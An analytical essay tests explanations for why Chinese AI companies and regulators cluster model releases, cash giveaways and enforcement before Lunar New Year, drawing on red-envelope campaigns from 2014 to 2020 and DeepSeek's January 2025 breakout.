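# Why Chinese technology firms and regulators act just before Lunar New Year

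## The holiday, the companies and the claim about timing

Lunar New Year, or Spring Festival, is China's main holiday. In the weeks before it in 2026, Chinese AI companies released one new model after another and gave away billions of yuan to people who tried their apps. Two national regulators issued warnings and penalties at the same time. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), a round-up in an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology, attributed the timing of both to attention, because at New Year the whole country is at home and online and notices whatever a company or an agency announces. That may be right, but the activity could also cluster before the holiday without anyone seeking attention, because offices are about to shut, rivals are watching one another, or regulators have seasonal work to do.

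### The holiday

Lunar New Year's Day is the first day of the first month of the Chinese calendar, so its Western date changes each year (29 January in 2025, 17 February in 2026, 6 February in 2027). The customs centre on the family. UNESCO's *Spring Festival, Social Practices of the Chinese People* (2024) describes people cleaning the house and stocking up on food beforehand, eating together and staying up late on New Year's Eve, and visiting elders, relatives, friends and neighbours during the festival.

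The official break in 2026 ran for nine days, from Sunday 15 February to Monday 23 February. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *9 Days off in a Row For Upcoming Spring Festival Holiday* (2026), the Saturdays on either side, 14 and 28 February, were ordinary working days, so 14 February was the last working day before the holiday. New Year's Eve, 16 February, fell within the break. The pre-holiday window, the four weeks ending on New Year's Eve, ran from 20 January to 16 February.

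On 5 November 2026, the general office of China's cabinet (国务院办公厅, 2026) announced that the next Lunar New Year holiday would run from 5 to 13 February 2027, with the Sundays of 31 January and 14 February as working days. Companies planning a launch therefore had three months' notice of when their staff would leave. The office also told local governments and ministries to keep people on duty through the holidays and to report any major emergency, so government offices have fewer staff at New Year but don't close completely.

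Many Chinese people work far from their families and travel home for the Spring Festival in a rush known as *chunyun*. In 2026 it lasted 40 days, from 2 February to 13 March. China Daily's *China sees record-high inter-regional trips in Spring Festival travel rush* (2026) gave the Ministry of Transport's total as 9.41 billion trips between regions, a record and 4.3 percent more than the year before. Roads carried 8.74 billion of them, railways 540 million and aircraft about 94 million. The total is equivalent to between six and seven trips for every person in the country.

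More than 2.8 billion of those trips fell within the nine-day break, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China records over 2.8 bln inter-regional trips during Spring Festival holiday* (2026). That is roughly 310 million a day, against roughly 210 million a day over the rest of the travel rush. On these figures, many people travel during the holiday rather than staying at home. They go home and then go visiting, but they take their phones with them, which matters more for an argument about attention than whether they are at home.

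China had 1.125 billion internet users in December 2025, four-fifths of the population, according to *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), a survey from the official China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). Of these users, 99.6 percent went online by phone, and 1.074 billion watched short videos. Generative AI had 602 million users, 353 million more than a year earlier, so the market the AI companies were competing for had more than doubled. The average user spent 32.5 hours a week online, but CNNIC averages that figure over the preceding half-year, so it does not show whether use rises at New Year.

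New Year's Eve certainly adds a programme that much of the country watches at once. The Spring Festival Gala is a variety show that the state broadcaster, China Media Group, has put on every New Year's Eve since 1983. In 2026 it began at 20:00 on 16 February, as CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival Gala/Opening* (2026) recorded. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international channel, reported an average of 325 million viewers and listeners at any given minute, a peak above 400 million, and 79.29 percent of the national television audience, the highest share in 13 years. By midnight the show had reached 677 million viewers across all platforms, according to Chen's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026).

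A much larger figure, 23.063 billion, also circulated. It counts views, about twenty for every internet user in China, so it doesn't show how many people watched. All these figures come from the broadcaster or state media, which have an interest in reporting a large audience. Even if the figures were greatly exaggerated, the audience would still be in the hundreds of millions.

Technology firms pay to partner with the Gala. In 2026 the official AI cloud partner was Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, but Caixin Global (2026) judged that ByteDance's consumer chatbot, Doubao, got more attention by appearing repeatedly on screen. Doubao had 1.9 billion interactions during the show. Four robot makers were also partners, and according to CGTN, AI and humanoid robots drew about a fifth of the attention the programme received.

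People traditionally give red envelopes of cash at New Year for luck (Michigan Public, 2026), and now send many of them through phone apps. The custom lets companies hand out small sums of money through their apps as a festive sales promotion, a giveaway that might look desperate at another time of year.

### The companies and the regulators

Eight companies recur in what follows.

| Company | What it is | Main AI app or model |
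|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Startup in Hangzhou | DeepSeek chatbot; V3 and R1 models |
| ByteDance | Owner of the short-video app Douyin | Doubao app; Seedance video models |
| Alibaba | E-commerce group | Qwen, the name of both its app and its models |
| Tencent | Owner of the messaging app WeChat | Yuanbao app |
| Baidu | Search-engine company | Wenxin, or Ernie in English |
| Zhipu | AI developer | GLM models |
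| MiniMax | AI developer | M2 series of models |
| Moonshot AI | Startup | Kimi, the name of both its chatbot and its models |

Large and small AI companies want different things from the holiday. Michigan Public named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the big firms that dominate the field. Each already has a large consumer business and can afford to buy users for its AI app. By ChinaTalk's tally, Alibaba committed 3 billion yuan to holiday promotions for Qwen, Tencent 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million for Wenxin. ChinaTalk also reported that Zhipu and MiniMax were advertising their newest models as tools for coding and general work. Both had just listed their shares in Hong Kong, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, so they may also have had investors in mind.

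The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition, pricing and consumer law, and is the agency that looks into companies giving money away. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and AI services. The CAC announced one of its seasonal clean-ups on 12 February, three days before the holiday began (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*).

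### What ChinaTalk claimed

ChinaTalk wrote that companies "treat the New Year cutoff like a product-launch deadline" because they know that a strong release just before the holiday will win press coverage while "the whole country is at home scrolling on social media". It also wrote that regulators "have learned to time their moves" and bring out new rules and penalties "when attention is at its peak".

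These lines open a news round-up, and it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a study, but they do make a causal claim. The evidence for it is in the rest of the round-up, and for the companies it consists of a list of releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 26 January. Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 both came out on 12 February, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0 on 13 February. On Lunar New Year's Eve, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and the payments company Ant Group released a model called Ling-2.5-1T. ChinaTalk also discussed two new video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 from the video company Kuaishou.

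The list for the regulators is much shorter, with one SAMR warning about the giveaways and one CAC enforcement notice about AI-generated content that lacked labels or misled people. The notice reports penalties, but neither item is a new rule. The CAC was enforcing existing labelling requirements. "Learned" also implies a change of habit over several years, and two acts from a single winter are weak evidence of that.

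The claim also doesn't directly cover giveaways, which ChinaTalk mentioned only as something SAMR objected to. Asia Society's *China 5*, a weekly briefing from the same month, extended the attention argument to them. It described the holiday as the best time for a company to make its app the one people open by default, because hundreds of millions of them spend long hours on their phones. Releasing a model, paying people to use an app and announcing a penalty are different acts, and an explanation that fits one may fit the others badly. A cash giveaway needs a large consumer audience, but it is less obvious that GLM-5 does, since Zhipu built it for long programming tasks and its most likely customers were about to take nine days off work.

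The half of the claim about companies also combines two reasons for releasing near the holiday, and they favour different dates. The first is a deadline, with firms racing to ship, in ChinaTalk's words, "before everyone disappears for the break". The second is an audience, because people are at home with time to look at their phones. If staff, customers and journalists are about to leave, a firm has reason to finish early but little reason to expect much coverage. If the audience gathers once the holiday starts, the best release date would seem to be during the break or on its eve, not in the working week before it, when people are still in the office or on a train. The two reasons could be reconciled if a model released on the 12th gives people something to talk about on the 17th, but that extra assumption needs its own evidence.

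A third reason, often given alongside these two but not by ChinaTalk, is competition with DeepSeek. DeepSeek became famous around the 2025 holiday, and on some accounts its rivals have aimed at the date ever since. ChinaTalk remarked only that more than a year had passed since DeepSeek's R1 model and that everyone was waiting for the next one. Reuters (2026) reported on 14 February that competitors were rushing out models to draw attention away from DeepSeek, or at least to avoid being caught off guard again. Two days earlier, *A year on from DeepSeek shock* (Baptista, 2026) had described those rivals as better prepared than the year before. Asia Society also linked the timing to DeepSeek.

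### Why bunching does not show intention

eWeek's *Alibaba Plans $431M Lunar New Year AI Push Amid Chatbot Battle* (2026) called the timing of Alibaba's spending "anything but coincidental". That is a safe inference for a giveaway modelled on red envelopes, which are traditionally given at Lunar New Year, but a much less safe one for model releases and regulatory notices.

The previous winter, in January 2025, Chinese firms were already releasing a cluster of updates ahead of New Year, before anyone could have been copying DeepSeek's holiday success. Fortune (2025) acknowledged that companies might simply have been releasing their best work before a break, and also reported that analysts suspected coordination. These explanations are very different, but the release dates are consistent with both.

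A cluster of release dates supports an explanation only to the extent that the explanation makes the cluster more likely than other explanations do. One alternative is chance, because these companies release models so often. Zhipu released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025 and GLM-5 only 52 days later. A company that kept up that pace and ignored the holiday would still have a release in a given four-week window more than half the time. On a more cautious assumption, if eight companies each released a major model once a quarter on dates unrelated to New Year, about two or three of them would have a release in the window by chance. But chance does not easily explain the five releases that ChinaTalk lists between 12 and 16 February. Something about those days probably mattered, though the dates alone are not enough to tell whether it was the audience, the office closing or a rival's imminent launch.

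A similar difficulty applies to regulators. Agencies that police promotions or online content will be busy when companies run promotions or people are online. Fire brigades are also busy at New Year, but not because they want publicity. Showing that a regulator timed an action to attract attention would require some evidence that it could have acted earlier or later and chose not to.

Evidence of planning is a stronger reason to rule out chance than bunching is. Osawa and Liu, in *ByteDance, Alibaba to Launch New Models in Race for AI Supremacy*, reported in advance that both companies were preparing flagship models for release around the holiday, which largely rules out chance in their case. The motive is still unclear, because a manager who wants the work finished before the staff go home also plans around the holiday.

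Two comparisons could help to separate the motives. The first is with the National Day holiday in October, which will last seven days in 2027 according to 国务院办公厅. Staff also leave then, but there is no Gala and there are no red envelopes. A similar rush of releases every September would suggest that companies want to finish before staff leave, while a rush only before New Year would suggest that they want the holiday audience or are following DeepSeek's example. The second comparison is between releases before and during the break. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 only hours before the new year began (Euronews, 2026), on the second day of the official holiday. A team that only wanted to finish before the break would have aimed for the 14th, so the timing looks like a bid for the audience, but a team that missed its deadline by two days would have released the model at the same time.

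## The case that firms want the holiday audience: red envelopes from 2014 to 2020

Chinese technology companies were paying to reach people at Lunar New Year long before they had chatbots to promote. From 2014 they gave out red envelopes through their apps, a practice Tencent started. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2015* (2015) lists the company's New Year envelopes among its efforts "to attract more users to use our payment platforms". Unlike release dates alone, a statement like this can establish a motive.

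This history is the best reason to believe ChinaTalk's explanation, at least for giveaways. But the gains didn't always last. During an expensive giveaway in 2019, Baidu nearly doubled its daily users in eight days, then lost most of the increase by March.

### From a gift to a bank card

Tencent added red envelopes to WeChat on 26 January 2014, and chose the twelfth anniversary of that date to start testing a social feature in Yuanbao (EyeShenzhen, 2026). Lunar New Year fell on 31 January in 2014, so people had five days to discover WeChat's red envelopes before the holiday.

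A WeChat user can send an envelope to one friend or drop it into a group chat. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the group version, which works like a small lottery. The sender chooses a total and a number of shares, and the first people to tap the envelope get one share each. If the sender puts in 10 yuan for five shares, the first person to tap receives a random amount between zero and 4 yuan, twice the average share. Each later person receives a random amount up to twice the average remaining share, and the last takes what is left. Everyone can expect 2 yuan on average, but some get much more than others. The whole group can see who got what, and WeChat marks the largest share as the "luckiest draw".

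Users had to link a bank card to WeChat to send an envelope. According to TechNode, a technology news site, recipients needed a card only to move the money out of WeChat or to accept an envelope above a certain size. Someone who received 2 yuan from an aunt could leave it in the app's wallet, but could then only send it on or spend it through WeChat's payment system, so Tencent gained a payment user even if the recipient never linked a card.

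Few people would bother to type their bank details into a chat app just to try a payment service, but many would do it on New Year's Eve, when their relatives are all sending money and they have not. Girault (2015), in *China's Web giants do battle over 'hong bao' ahead of New Year*, quoted Liu Xingliang, a Beijing data analyst, who expected people who had signed up for the envelopes to go on to make impulse purchases on their phones.

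Older relatives traditionally give the envelopes and younger ones receive them, so on WeChat the grandparents and uncles are the ones who need a linked card. They are probably the least likely to have one already, but over the holiday they spend a few days with younger relatives who can show them how to link one.

### WeChat in 2014 and 2015

The first campaign was small. Girault reported that about eight million users exchanged 40 million envelopes within ten days. WeChat had 396 million monthly users that March, so only about one in fifty took part. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, nevertheless called the campaign a "Pearl Harbour-like attack" on Alipay, the dominant payment service, run by an Alibaba affiliate. The share of Chinese mobile payments held by Tenpay, Tencent's payment service, rose from 4 percent before the campaign to 10 percent a year later, compared with Alipay's 82.6 percent.

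The envelopes don't account for all of that rise. In early 2014 Tencent was also subsidising taxi rides for people who paid through WeChat, which gave them a reason to link a card that had nothing to do with New Year. Tencent's marketing costs were 529 million yuan lower in the first quarter of 2015 than a year earlier, and it attributed the fall mainly to smaller taxi subsidies.

For the 2015 holiday, Tencent paid for a place in the Spring Festival Gala. At set moments in the show, viewers shook their phones for a chance to win money or coupons. TechNode reported 11 billion shakes and 500 million yuan in prizes, funded by businesses such as JD.com, Huawei and Haier. One viewer could have shaken a phone hundreds of times, so the number of envelopes is more informative. By Tencent's count, later repeated by TechNode (2019), people sent and received a billion envelopes during the Gala, 25 times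 as many as in the ten days of the first campaign.

Alibaba responded with about 600 million yuan in envelopes of its own, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba, Tencent spark battle for virtual red envelopes during ‘China’s Super Bowl’*. Tencent banned Alipay's envelopes from WeChat, citing security. Even so, Alipay counted more than 100 million participants in the four days after New Year's Eve, so a company could draw a large holiday audience without the Gala. The newspaper reported that many viewers paid more attention to their phones than to the show.

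Some accounts merge 2014 and 2015. EqualOcean's *Spring Festival Gala Might be the Vent for New Third Party Payment* places WeChat's Gala campaign in 2014 and reports a billion envelopes for that year. This mistake makes it look as if the red envelope feature relied on television from the start. In 2014 it spread through chat groups alone, and the Gala made it much bigger the following year.

### The 200 million bank cards

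The most famous claim about the 2015 campaign is that people linked 200 million bank cards to WeChat in two days. Chan and Segal (2020) state a version of it as fact in *Games, Memes, and Giveaways*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They write that Tencent paid just 8 million dollars to sponsor the Gala and obtained the payment details of more than 200 million users.

The number was doubtful from the beginning. TechNode described it as a rumour and noted that WeChat denied disclosing it. The South China Morning Post cited a report from the web portal NetEase that gave the same number but a different date, saying users had linked more than 200 million bank accounts before the holiday started.

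Tencent's own figures fit neither version. Tencent (2015) reported in its annual results that more than 100 million accounts had linked cards across WeChat and its older messaging service, QQ. Shine's *Over 100m users pay through Tencent’s WeChat and QQ* dated that total to the end of 2014 and said it was the first figure Tencent had released for its payment business. The results came out on 18 March, a month after the Gala, so the rumour had circulated with no official number to check it against. The combined total passed 200 million only in September 2015, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Nine Months* (2015).

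Tencent therefore gained at most roughly 100 million such accounts between December 31 and the following September. Even if all of them came during the holiday, the famous figure would be twice too large. Tencent's figure is for accounts and the story's is for cards, and one person can link several cards. But that could explain the gap only if nine months of growth happened in two days, with two cards linked for every new account. The real gain over the holiday is unknown. It may well have been tens of millions, which would still be an extraordinary result for one promotion.

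A less famous figure from the same night is even less credible. Yuan and colleagues mention a report that 55 percent of the Chinese population exchanged WeChat envelopes that day. That would be about 750 million people, more than WeChat's 549 million monthly users.

### Whether the gifts spread

The argument so far assumes that receiving envelopes leads people to send them. This is difficult to prove, because relatives who all send money on New Year's Eve may be celebrating the same holiday rather than responding to one another. WeChat's lottery can help solve this problem because it gives people different amounts at random.

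Yuan and colleagues, one of whom worked at Tencent, used data from October 2015 to February 2016 on 174,131 chat groups, about 3.45 million users and 36.6 million envelopes. They looked at envelopes that arrived after at least 24 hours without one. They compared people who had the same place in the queue and whose envelopes had the same total and number of shares, so only chance determined who got more.

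For every extra dollar a person received, they sent 18 cents back to the group within 24 hours, most of it within ten minutes. The increase came from more people deciding to send something, not from senders giving larger sums. When the researchers matched "luckiest draw" winners with people who had received the same amount without the label, the winners gave more in the next envelope. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to an informal rule in many groups that whoever wins the largest share sends next.

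During festivals, each dollar received led people to send back about 25 cents within 24 hours, compared with 13 cents at other times, although a gap that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.106). The gap was clearer in the first ten minutes, at 19 cents against 12 (p = 0.039). These festivals include all the main Chinese celebrations, not just New Year. In groups of relatives, the 24-hour effect was 19 cents, while there was no reliable effect among classmates or coworkers. The effect among relatives differed significantly from that among classmates, but not from that among coworkers. Older recipients responded more strongly than younger ones.

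This is good evidence that gifts prompt gifts, and fair evidence that they do so more at festivals. It is weaker evidence of how WeChat won new payment users. Everyone in the sample was already on WeChat, and the researchers kept only groups with at least three times as many envelopes as members, so they were studying enthusiasts. They measured money sent, not cards linked, and did not record whether people taught their relatives to use the app. The effect was also small. If recipients pass on 18 cents of each extra dollar, the extra money shrinks by more than four-fifths at each step and soon runs out. However, the experiment compared large shares with small ones, so it did not measure the effect of receiving any envelope at all, which might matter more than the amount.

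An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Online Red Packets* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2017), studied 61 million envelopes and found that money flowed on balance from older people to younger ones, as is customary. The largest flow between provinces went from Guangdong, where many migrants work, to Hunan, where many of them come from. The researchers suspected that migration explained this flow, and the same family ties also bring migrants home by train at New Year.

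### The price of the Gala

Alibaba took the Gala slot from Tencent in 2016. It paid 41 million dollars to outbid Tencent, according to *The red envelope war in 2018* (2018), an article from the Swiss business school IMD. If that figure and Chan and Segal's 8 million dollars are both right, the price rose fivefold in a year. Companies can buy advertising in any month, so a bidding war over one evening is strong evidence that they thought this audience was worth more than others, though it doesn't show that they were right.

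WeChat's growth without the Gala suggests that the slot mattered less than its price implied. IMD reported that WeChat users exchanged 14.2 billion envelopes on New Year's Eve in 2017, an increase of more than 75 percent on the year before. The 2016 total was therefore about eight billion, several times the 2015 figure, even though Alipay had the television audience that year. The habit had apparently become strong enough to spread without television. According to the Hong Kong financial site Finet (2019), WeChat stopped running holiday envelope campaigns from 2017, yet 823 million people sent or received its envelopes over six days of the 2019 holiday, 7 percent more than in 2018.

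Banks charged Tencent for transfers made through WeChat, and Tencent (2016) put the cost at more than 300 million yuan for January 2016 alone. In March 2016, it began charging users who withdrew more than a certain amount to their bank accounts, which gave them another reason to spend the money inside WeChat.

Alipay kept the Gala in 2017, and Alibaba's shopping app Taobao took over in 2018 and spent nearly a billion yuan on envelopes. To copy the social part of WeChat's success, Alipay also ran a game in which users collected five "lucky cards", swapping them with friends, to qualify for a share of a cash prize. IMD credits the game with 1.1 billion new connections between users. Finet reported that 450 million people, about a third of the population, played it in 2019. A list of friends is of little use to a payment app unless they send each other money, so this game also led people towards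 the product.

### Baidu in 2019

Baidu bought the 2019 slot to get more people to use its search app, which lagged far behind the apps of Tencent and Alibaba. The campaign ran for eight days from 28 January and ended with the Gala on 4 February. To win money, users followed the television hosts' instructions, such as shaking their phones and searching in the app, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu seeks to play catch up in mobile app race*.

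Baidu's Spring Gala sponsorship was a major success by the usual measures. Campaign Asia's *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship* (2019) cited company figures that daily active users rose from 160 million to 300 million. Viewers interacted with the promotion 20.8 billion times. WeChat blocked Baidu's links, as it had once blocked Alipay's, but people still found the app. China Internet Watch (2019) relayed a report that demand crashed Xiaomi's and Huawei's app stores.

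Accounts of the campaign's cost range from 1 billion to 1.9 billion yuan, perhaps because some cover only part of it. Baidu's finance chief used the higher figure when he explained the next quarterly results to the Chinese press. Liao (2019) reported in *Baidu Posts First Quarterly Loss Since Listing* that the company lost 327 million yuan in the first three months of 2019, its first quarterly loss since its 2005 listing. The finance chief said the giveaway had affected the results but called the campaign a great success.

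The giveaway was nearly six times the loss, so Baidu would probably have made a profit without it. But Baidu (2019) also reported that content costs had risen by 47 percent, or about 2 billion yuan, largely because of its video service iQIYI. That increase could explain the loss almost as well.

The same document contains the best available evidence on whether the users stayed. The Baidu app had 174 million daily users in March 2019, 14 million more than before the campaign, so only a tenth of the 140 million gained by New Year's Eve remained a month or so later. Some of the 14 million would have come anyway. The March figure was 28 percent higher than a year before, which implies about 136 million users in March 2018 and growth of a little over 2 million a month up to the start of the campaign. At that rate, the app would have gained roughly 4 million users by March without any giveaway.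 The campaign therefore added perhaps 10 million, at a cost of about 190 yuan each.

That rough estimate can't give a true retention rate because it compares totals instead of following individuals. If many old users left in February, more of the new ones must have stayed than it suggests. It also misses anyone who kept the app and opened it once a week. Still, these figures are weak evidence of a lasting change in what people used.

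The contrast with WeChat is fairly simple to explain. A WeChat envelope was a payment, so nobody could send one without using the payment service, and each new user gave their relatives another reason to join. One New Year's Eve, WeChat let people post blurred photos that friends could see clearly only by sending the owner a small random sum. IMD's *The red envelope war* reports 29 million photos and 192 million envelopes in a few hours. Baidu gave away its own money, and people had to open the search app to get it. Some had to type a search, but once they had been paid, they and their relatives had no more need of a search engine than before. TechNode quoted one person who would rather give up the money than download the apps.

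Baidu did require winners to link a bank card to Du Xiaoman Financial before they could withdraw their cash, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019). But this requirement did nothing for Baidu's search app, and it did little for its finance business because Baidu had divested Du Xiaoman the year before.

### Kuaishou in 2020, and why campaigns start early

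In 2020 the Gala slot went to the short-video company Kuaishou, which pledged $146 million (about a billion yuan) in envelopes. Chan and Segal, writing on New Year's Eve, also listed $146 million in promotions from Taobao and $290 million in sponsored prizes from ByteDance's Douyin. Users could win some of Douyin's money by playing games that produced videos for others to watch. This was closer to WeChat's approach than to Baidu's, because people earned the gift by using the product for its normal purpose.

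Nobody can say how well the 2020 red envelopes worked, because the first wave of COVID-19 kept most of the country indoors that holiday. According to Statista's *Increase of daily active app category users during Spring Festival in China*, short-video apps as a group gained around 82 million daily users compared with the period before the epidemic. People stuck at home would have watched more videos even without being paid.

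Chan and Segal thought that companies should launch new features at New Year because people are then "most open to trying new things". Their only evidence was WeChat's success. Baidu's experience suggests a narrower rule, that people will try almost anything for money during the holiday but keep using what their families also use.

The campaigns help explain why a company would act before the holiday if the audience gathers during it. WeChat's envelopes appeared five days before New Year's Day, and Baidu's campaign began a week before the Gala. Both drew their largest crowd on New Year's Eve, but people needed time beforehand to install the app, learn the game and tell their relatives. The app store crashes of 2019 show the risk of leaving this until the night. An early start is therefore consistent with wanting the holiday audience, at least for a product that people must install or learn.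 The argument is weaker for a new AI model inside an app that people already have, since the company can switch it on for everyone at once.

In 2026, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, said that the Yuanbao giveaway was meant to recreate the momentum of WeChat's red envelopes, Sun (2026) reported.

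## The case that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 set the date

Tencent meant its Yuanbao giveaway to repeat a success from twelve years earlier. The companies that released AI models in February 2026 may have been thinking of DeepSeek's success in January 2025. DeepSeek, a startup owned by a Chinese hedge fund and little known outside the industry, became world-famous in the last ten days before Lunar New Year. On this account, its rivals concluded either that the holiday was a good time to launch or that it was risky to be away from work then, and they have planned around it ever since.

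This could explain a release like GLM-5, which has little to offer a holiday audience. Zhipu competes with DeepSeek whoever its customers are, so it has reason to care when DeepSeek releases a model.

### From V3 to New Year's Day

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), on 26 December 2024, according to its *Change Log* (2026). V3 stood out because it was cheap. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training it at 5.6 million dollars. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, recalled that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this a "joke of a budget".

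On 10 January 2025 DeepSeek released a chatbot app that ran on its V3 model (Baptista, 2025, *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*). R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, followed on Monday 20 January. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and that anyone could download it, adapt it and use it commercially.

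By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT on the iPhone, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. It was the top free app in Apple's US store. Investors began to doubt that AI companies would need as many expensive chips as expected. That day Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, lost $593 billion in market value. *These are China's new AI models* (Desmarais, 2026) puts the fall in its share price at 17 percent.

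New York trading ends at five in the morning Beijing time, so people in China woke up on Tuesday 28 January, Lunar New Year's Eve, to the news that the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek had set off one of the largest one-day dollar losses in the history of the American stock market.

The holiday can't have started DeepSeek's rise, although it may have magnified it. R1 came out nine days before New Year's Day, and the app had reached the top of the US chart before New Year's Eve. Some later accounts still put the whole rise inside the holiday. Baptista wrote in February 2026 that it happened "during China's Spring Festival holiday", and Asia Society called it a "surprise holiday breakout".

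### What the holiday could have added

Two of DeepSeek's largest rivals responded quickly to R1. ByteDance updated its main model on 22 January, two days after R1, and claimed that it beat o1 on a mathematics test. Alibaba released a new model at New Year itself. With rivals' engineers leaving for the holiday, DeepSeek might otherwise have had the news to itself for a week or more.

The holiday may also have helped DeepSeek spread, because families had time to try a free app and relatives to show it to, much as they had with WeChat's red envelopes. But the best-known evidence of DeepSeek's success is American and did not depend on anyone in China being on holiday. Apple's US chart is based on American downloads, and the investors who sold Nvidia were trading in New York, where 27 January was an ordinary Monday.

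Chinese news organisations had a national success story to run while the country was off work. By March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, was describing DeepSeek's status as "akin to national treasure" and reporting that its executives had forbidden some researchers to travel abroad. The government had taken an interest earlier. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was invited to a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on 20 January, the day R1 came out and a week before the market fell. The story would surely have been big news in China in any month, though New Year's Eve gave people a good opportunity to discuss it.

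DeepSeek's next major model, V4, offers a rough comparison because it was released in April 2026, outside the Lunar New Year holiday. Its reception was much cooler than R1's, and Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) said it "landed flat". But the holiday is only one of many differences between the two releases. R1 had matched a leading American model and surprised almost everyone, while DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 trailed the leaders by three to six months, and the industry had been waiting for V4 for over a year.

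### How rivals responded

Alibaba responded with Qwen2.5-Max. Baptista dated the release to Wednesday 29 January, while *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, dated it to the evening of the 28th. The time difference between Germany and China could explain the discrepancy.

In January 2025 Baptista, an experienced reporter, called the timing "unusual", because most Chinese people were off work and with their families, and took it as a sign of the pressure that DeepSeek had put on its domestic competitors. When Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on New Year's Eve a year later, reporters had been expecting it for weeks. At least people's expectations of the holiday had changed between the two releases.

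DeepSeek's success could have changed when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, but Alibaba can hardly have built the model in answer to R1, because large models take much longer to train than the nine days between the two releases. In its announcement, Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-Max with V3 and American models, and claimed that it beat them on almost every measure.

The best evidence of alarm inside a rival came five months later, when Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told a conference in Paris that the company had realised it was behind. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough* (2025), Tsai recalled the engineering leads telling staff to cancel their holiday, stay in the company and "sleep in the office". His story is more believable because executives don't usually volunteer that a small competitor surprised them.

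Tsai was less careful about the sequence. He said that Alibaba launched "our version, which is the Qwen series of models" within a few weeks, but Qwen was much older than that. Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, reported that Alibaba had claimed more than 90,000 corporate clients for it by May 2024. Tsai told this story about the winter of 2025 to show how competitive Chinese technology companies are. He did not say that Alibaba had chosen its 2026 release date because of those events.

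### What Reuters inferred in 2026

No company has given DeepSeek's success as its reason for releasing before the 2026 holiday. That explanation comes largely from the Reuters article of 14 February, which The Standard carried in Hong Kong. Reuters cited no source for its account of the motives of DeepSeek's rivals, and repeated the account in an update on 20 February, after the holiday had begun.

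Two days before the first of those articles, Reuters had published Baptista's longer piece and wrote in its summary line that the releases "echo DeepSeek's playbook". Neither of the two analysts quoted by name discussed dates. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura Consulting said that expectations were high and that it would be a surprise if some of the new models disappointed. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said DeepSeek had shown that a company with limited resources can build a very good model. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

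The inference still deserves some weight, because reporters who cover these companies every week hear things they can't attribute. But a company trying to steal the spotlight would behave differently from one trying to avoid a surprise.

A company that wants to draw attention away from DeepSeek has to know roughly when DeepSeek will release a model. In early 2026, its rivals thought they knew when V4 would come out. The Information reported on 9 January that it would arrive "in the coming weeks", citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan. TrendForce's *ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek Reportedly Ready February Model Launches, Fueling China's AI Race* (2026) collected similar reports at the end of the month. A rival who believed these reports had an obvious reason to release just before V4, because reviewers would then compare its model with DeepSeek's older ones.

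That is a good reason to hurry, and it doesn't depend on a holiday audience. If The Information had reported that V4 was due in June, the same reasoning would have favored a release in late May. The holiday matters only because people expected DeepSeek to release around New Year again.

A company could avoid being surprised without releasing its model early, by finishing it, keeping a few engineers on call and waiting. But an early release lets the engineers go home for the holiday, which Alibaba's engineers couldn't do in 2025.

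The fear was reasonable, and DeepSeek could evidently hurt its rivals outside the Lunar New Year season too. When V4 appeared on Friday 24 April, shares in MiniMax and in Zhipu, which trades as Knowledge Atlas, fell by more than 9 percent, according to Gordon.

### The releases that came before the precedent

Lim's article, published on Lunar New Year's Eve, describes several models that other Chinese companies also released in January 2025. In the middle of the month, MiniMax released a tool for generating speech and the MiniMax-01 family, which included a general language model and one that could also interpret images. In the week DeepSeek released R1, Tencent released Hunyuan3D-2.0, which makes three-dimensional objects for video games. On 27 January, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can analyse pictures and operate a phone or computer.

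Including DeepSeek and ByteDance, five of the eight companies in this account released something in the four weeks before Lunar New Year's Day 2025. Some of the releases were minor, so the number isn't directly comparable to a count of major models. But MiniMax released its models before R1 was public, and Tencent's tool for making game characters seems unlikely to have been a response to a chatbot.

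One earlier January doesn't establish a custom, but it shows that Chinese companies could fill the weeks before the holiday with releases without DeepSeek's example. DeepSeek may still have made the 2026 rush bigger, though not necessarily by making anyone care about the date.

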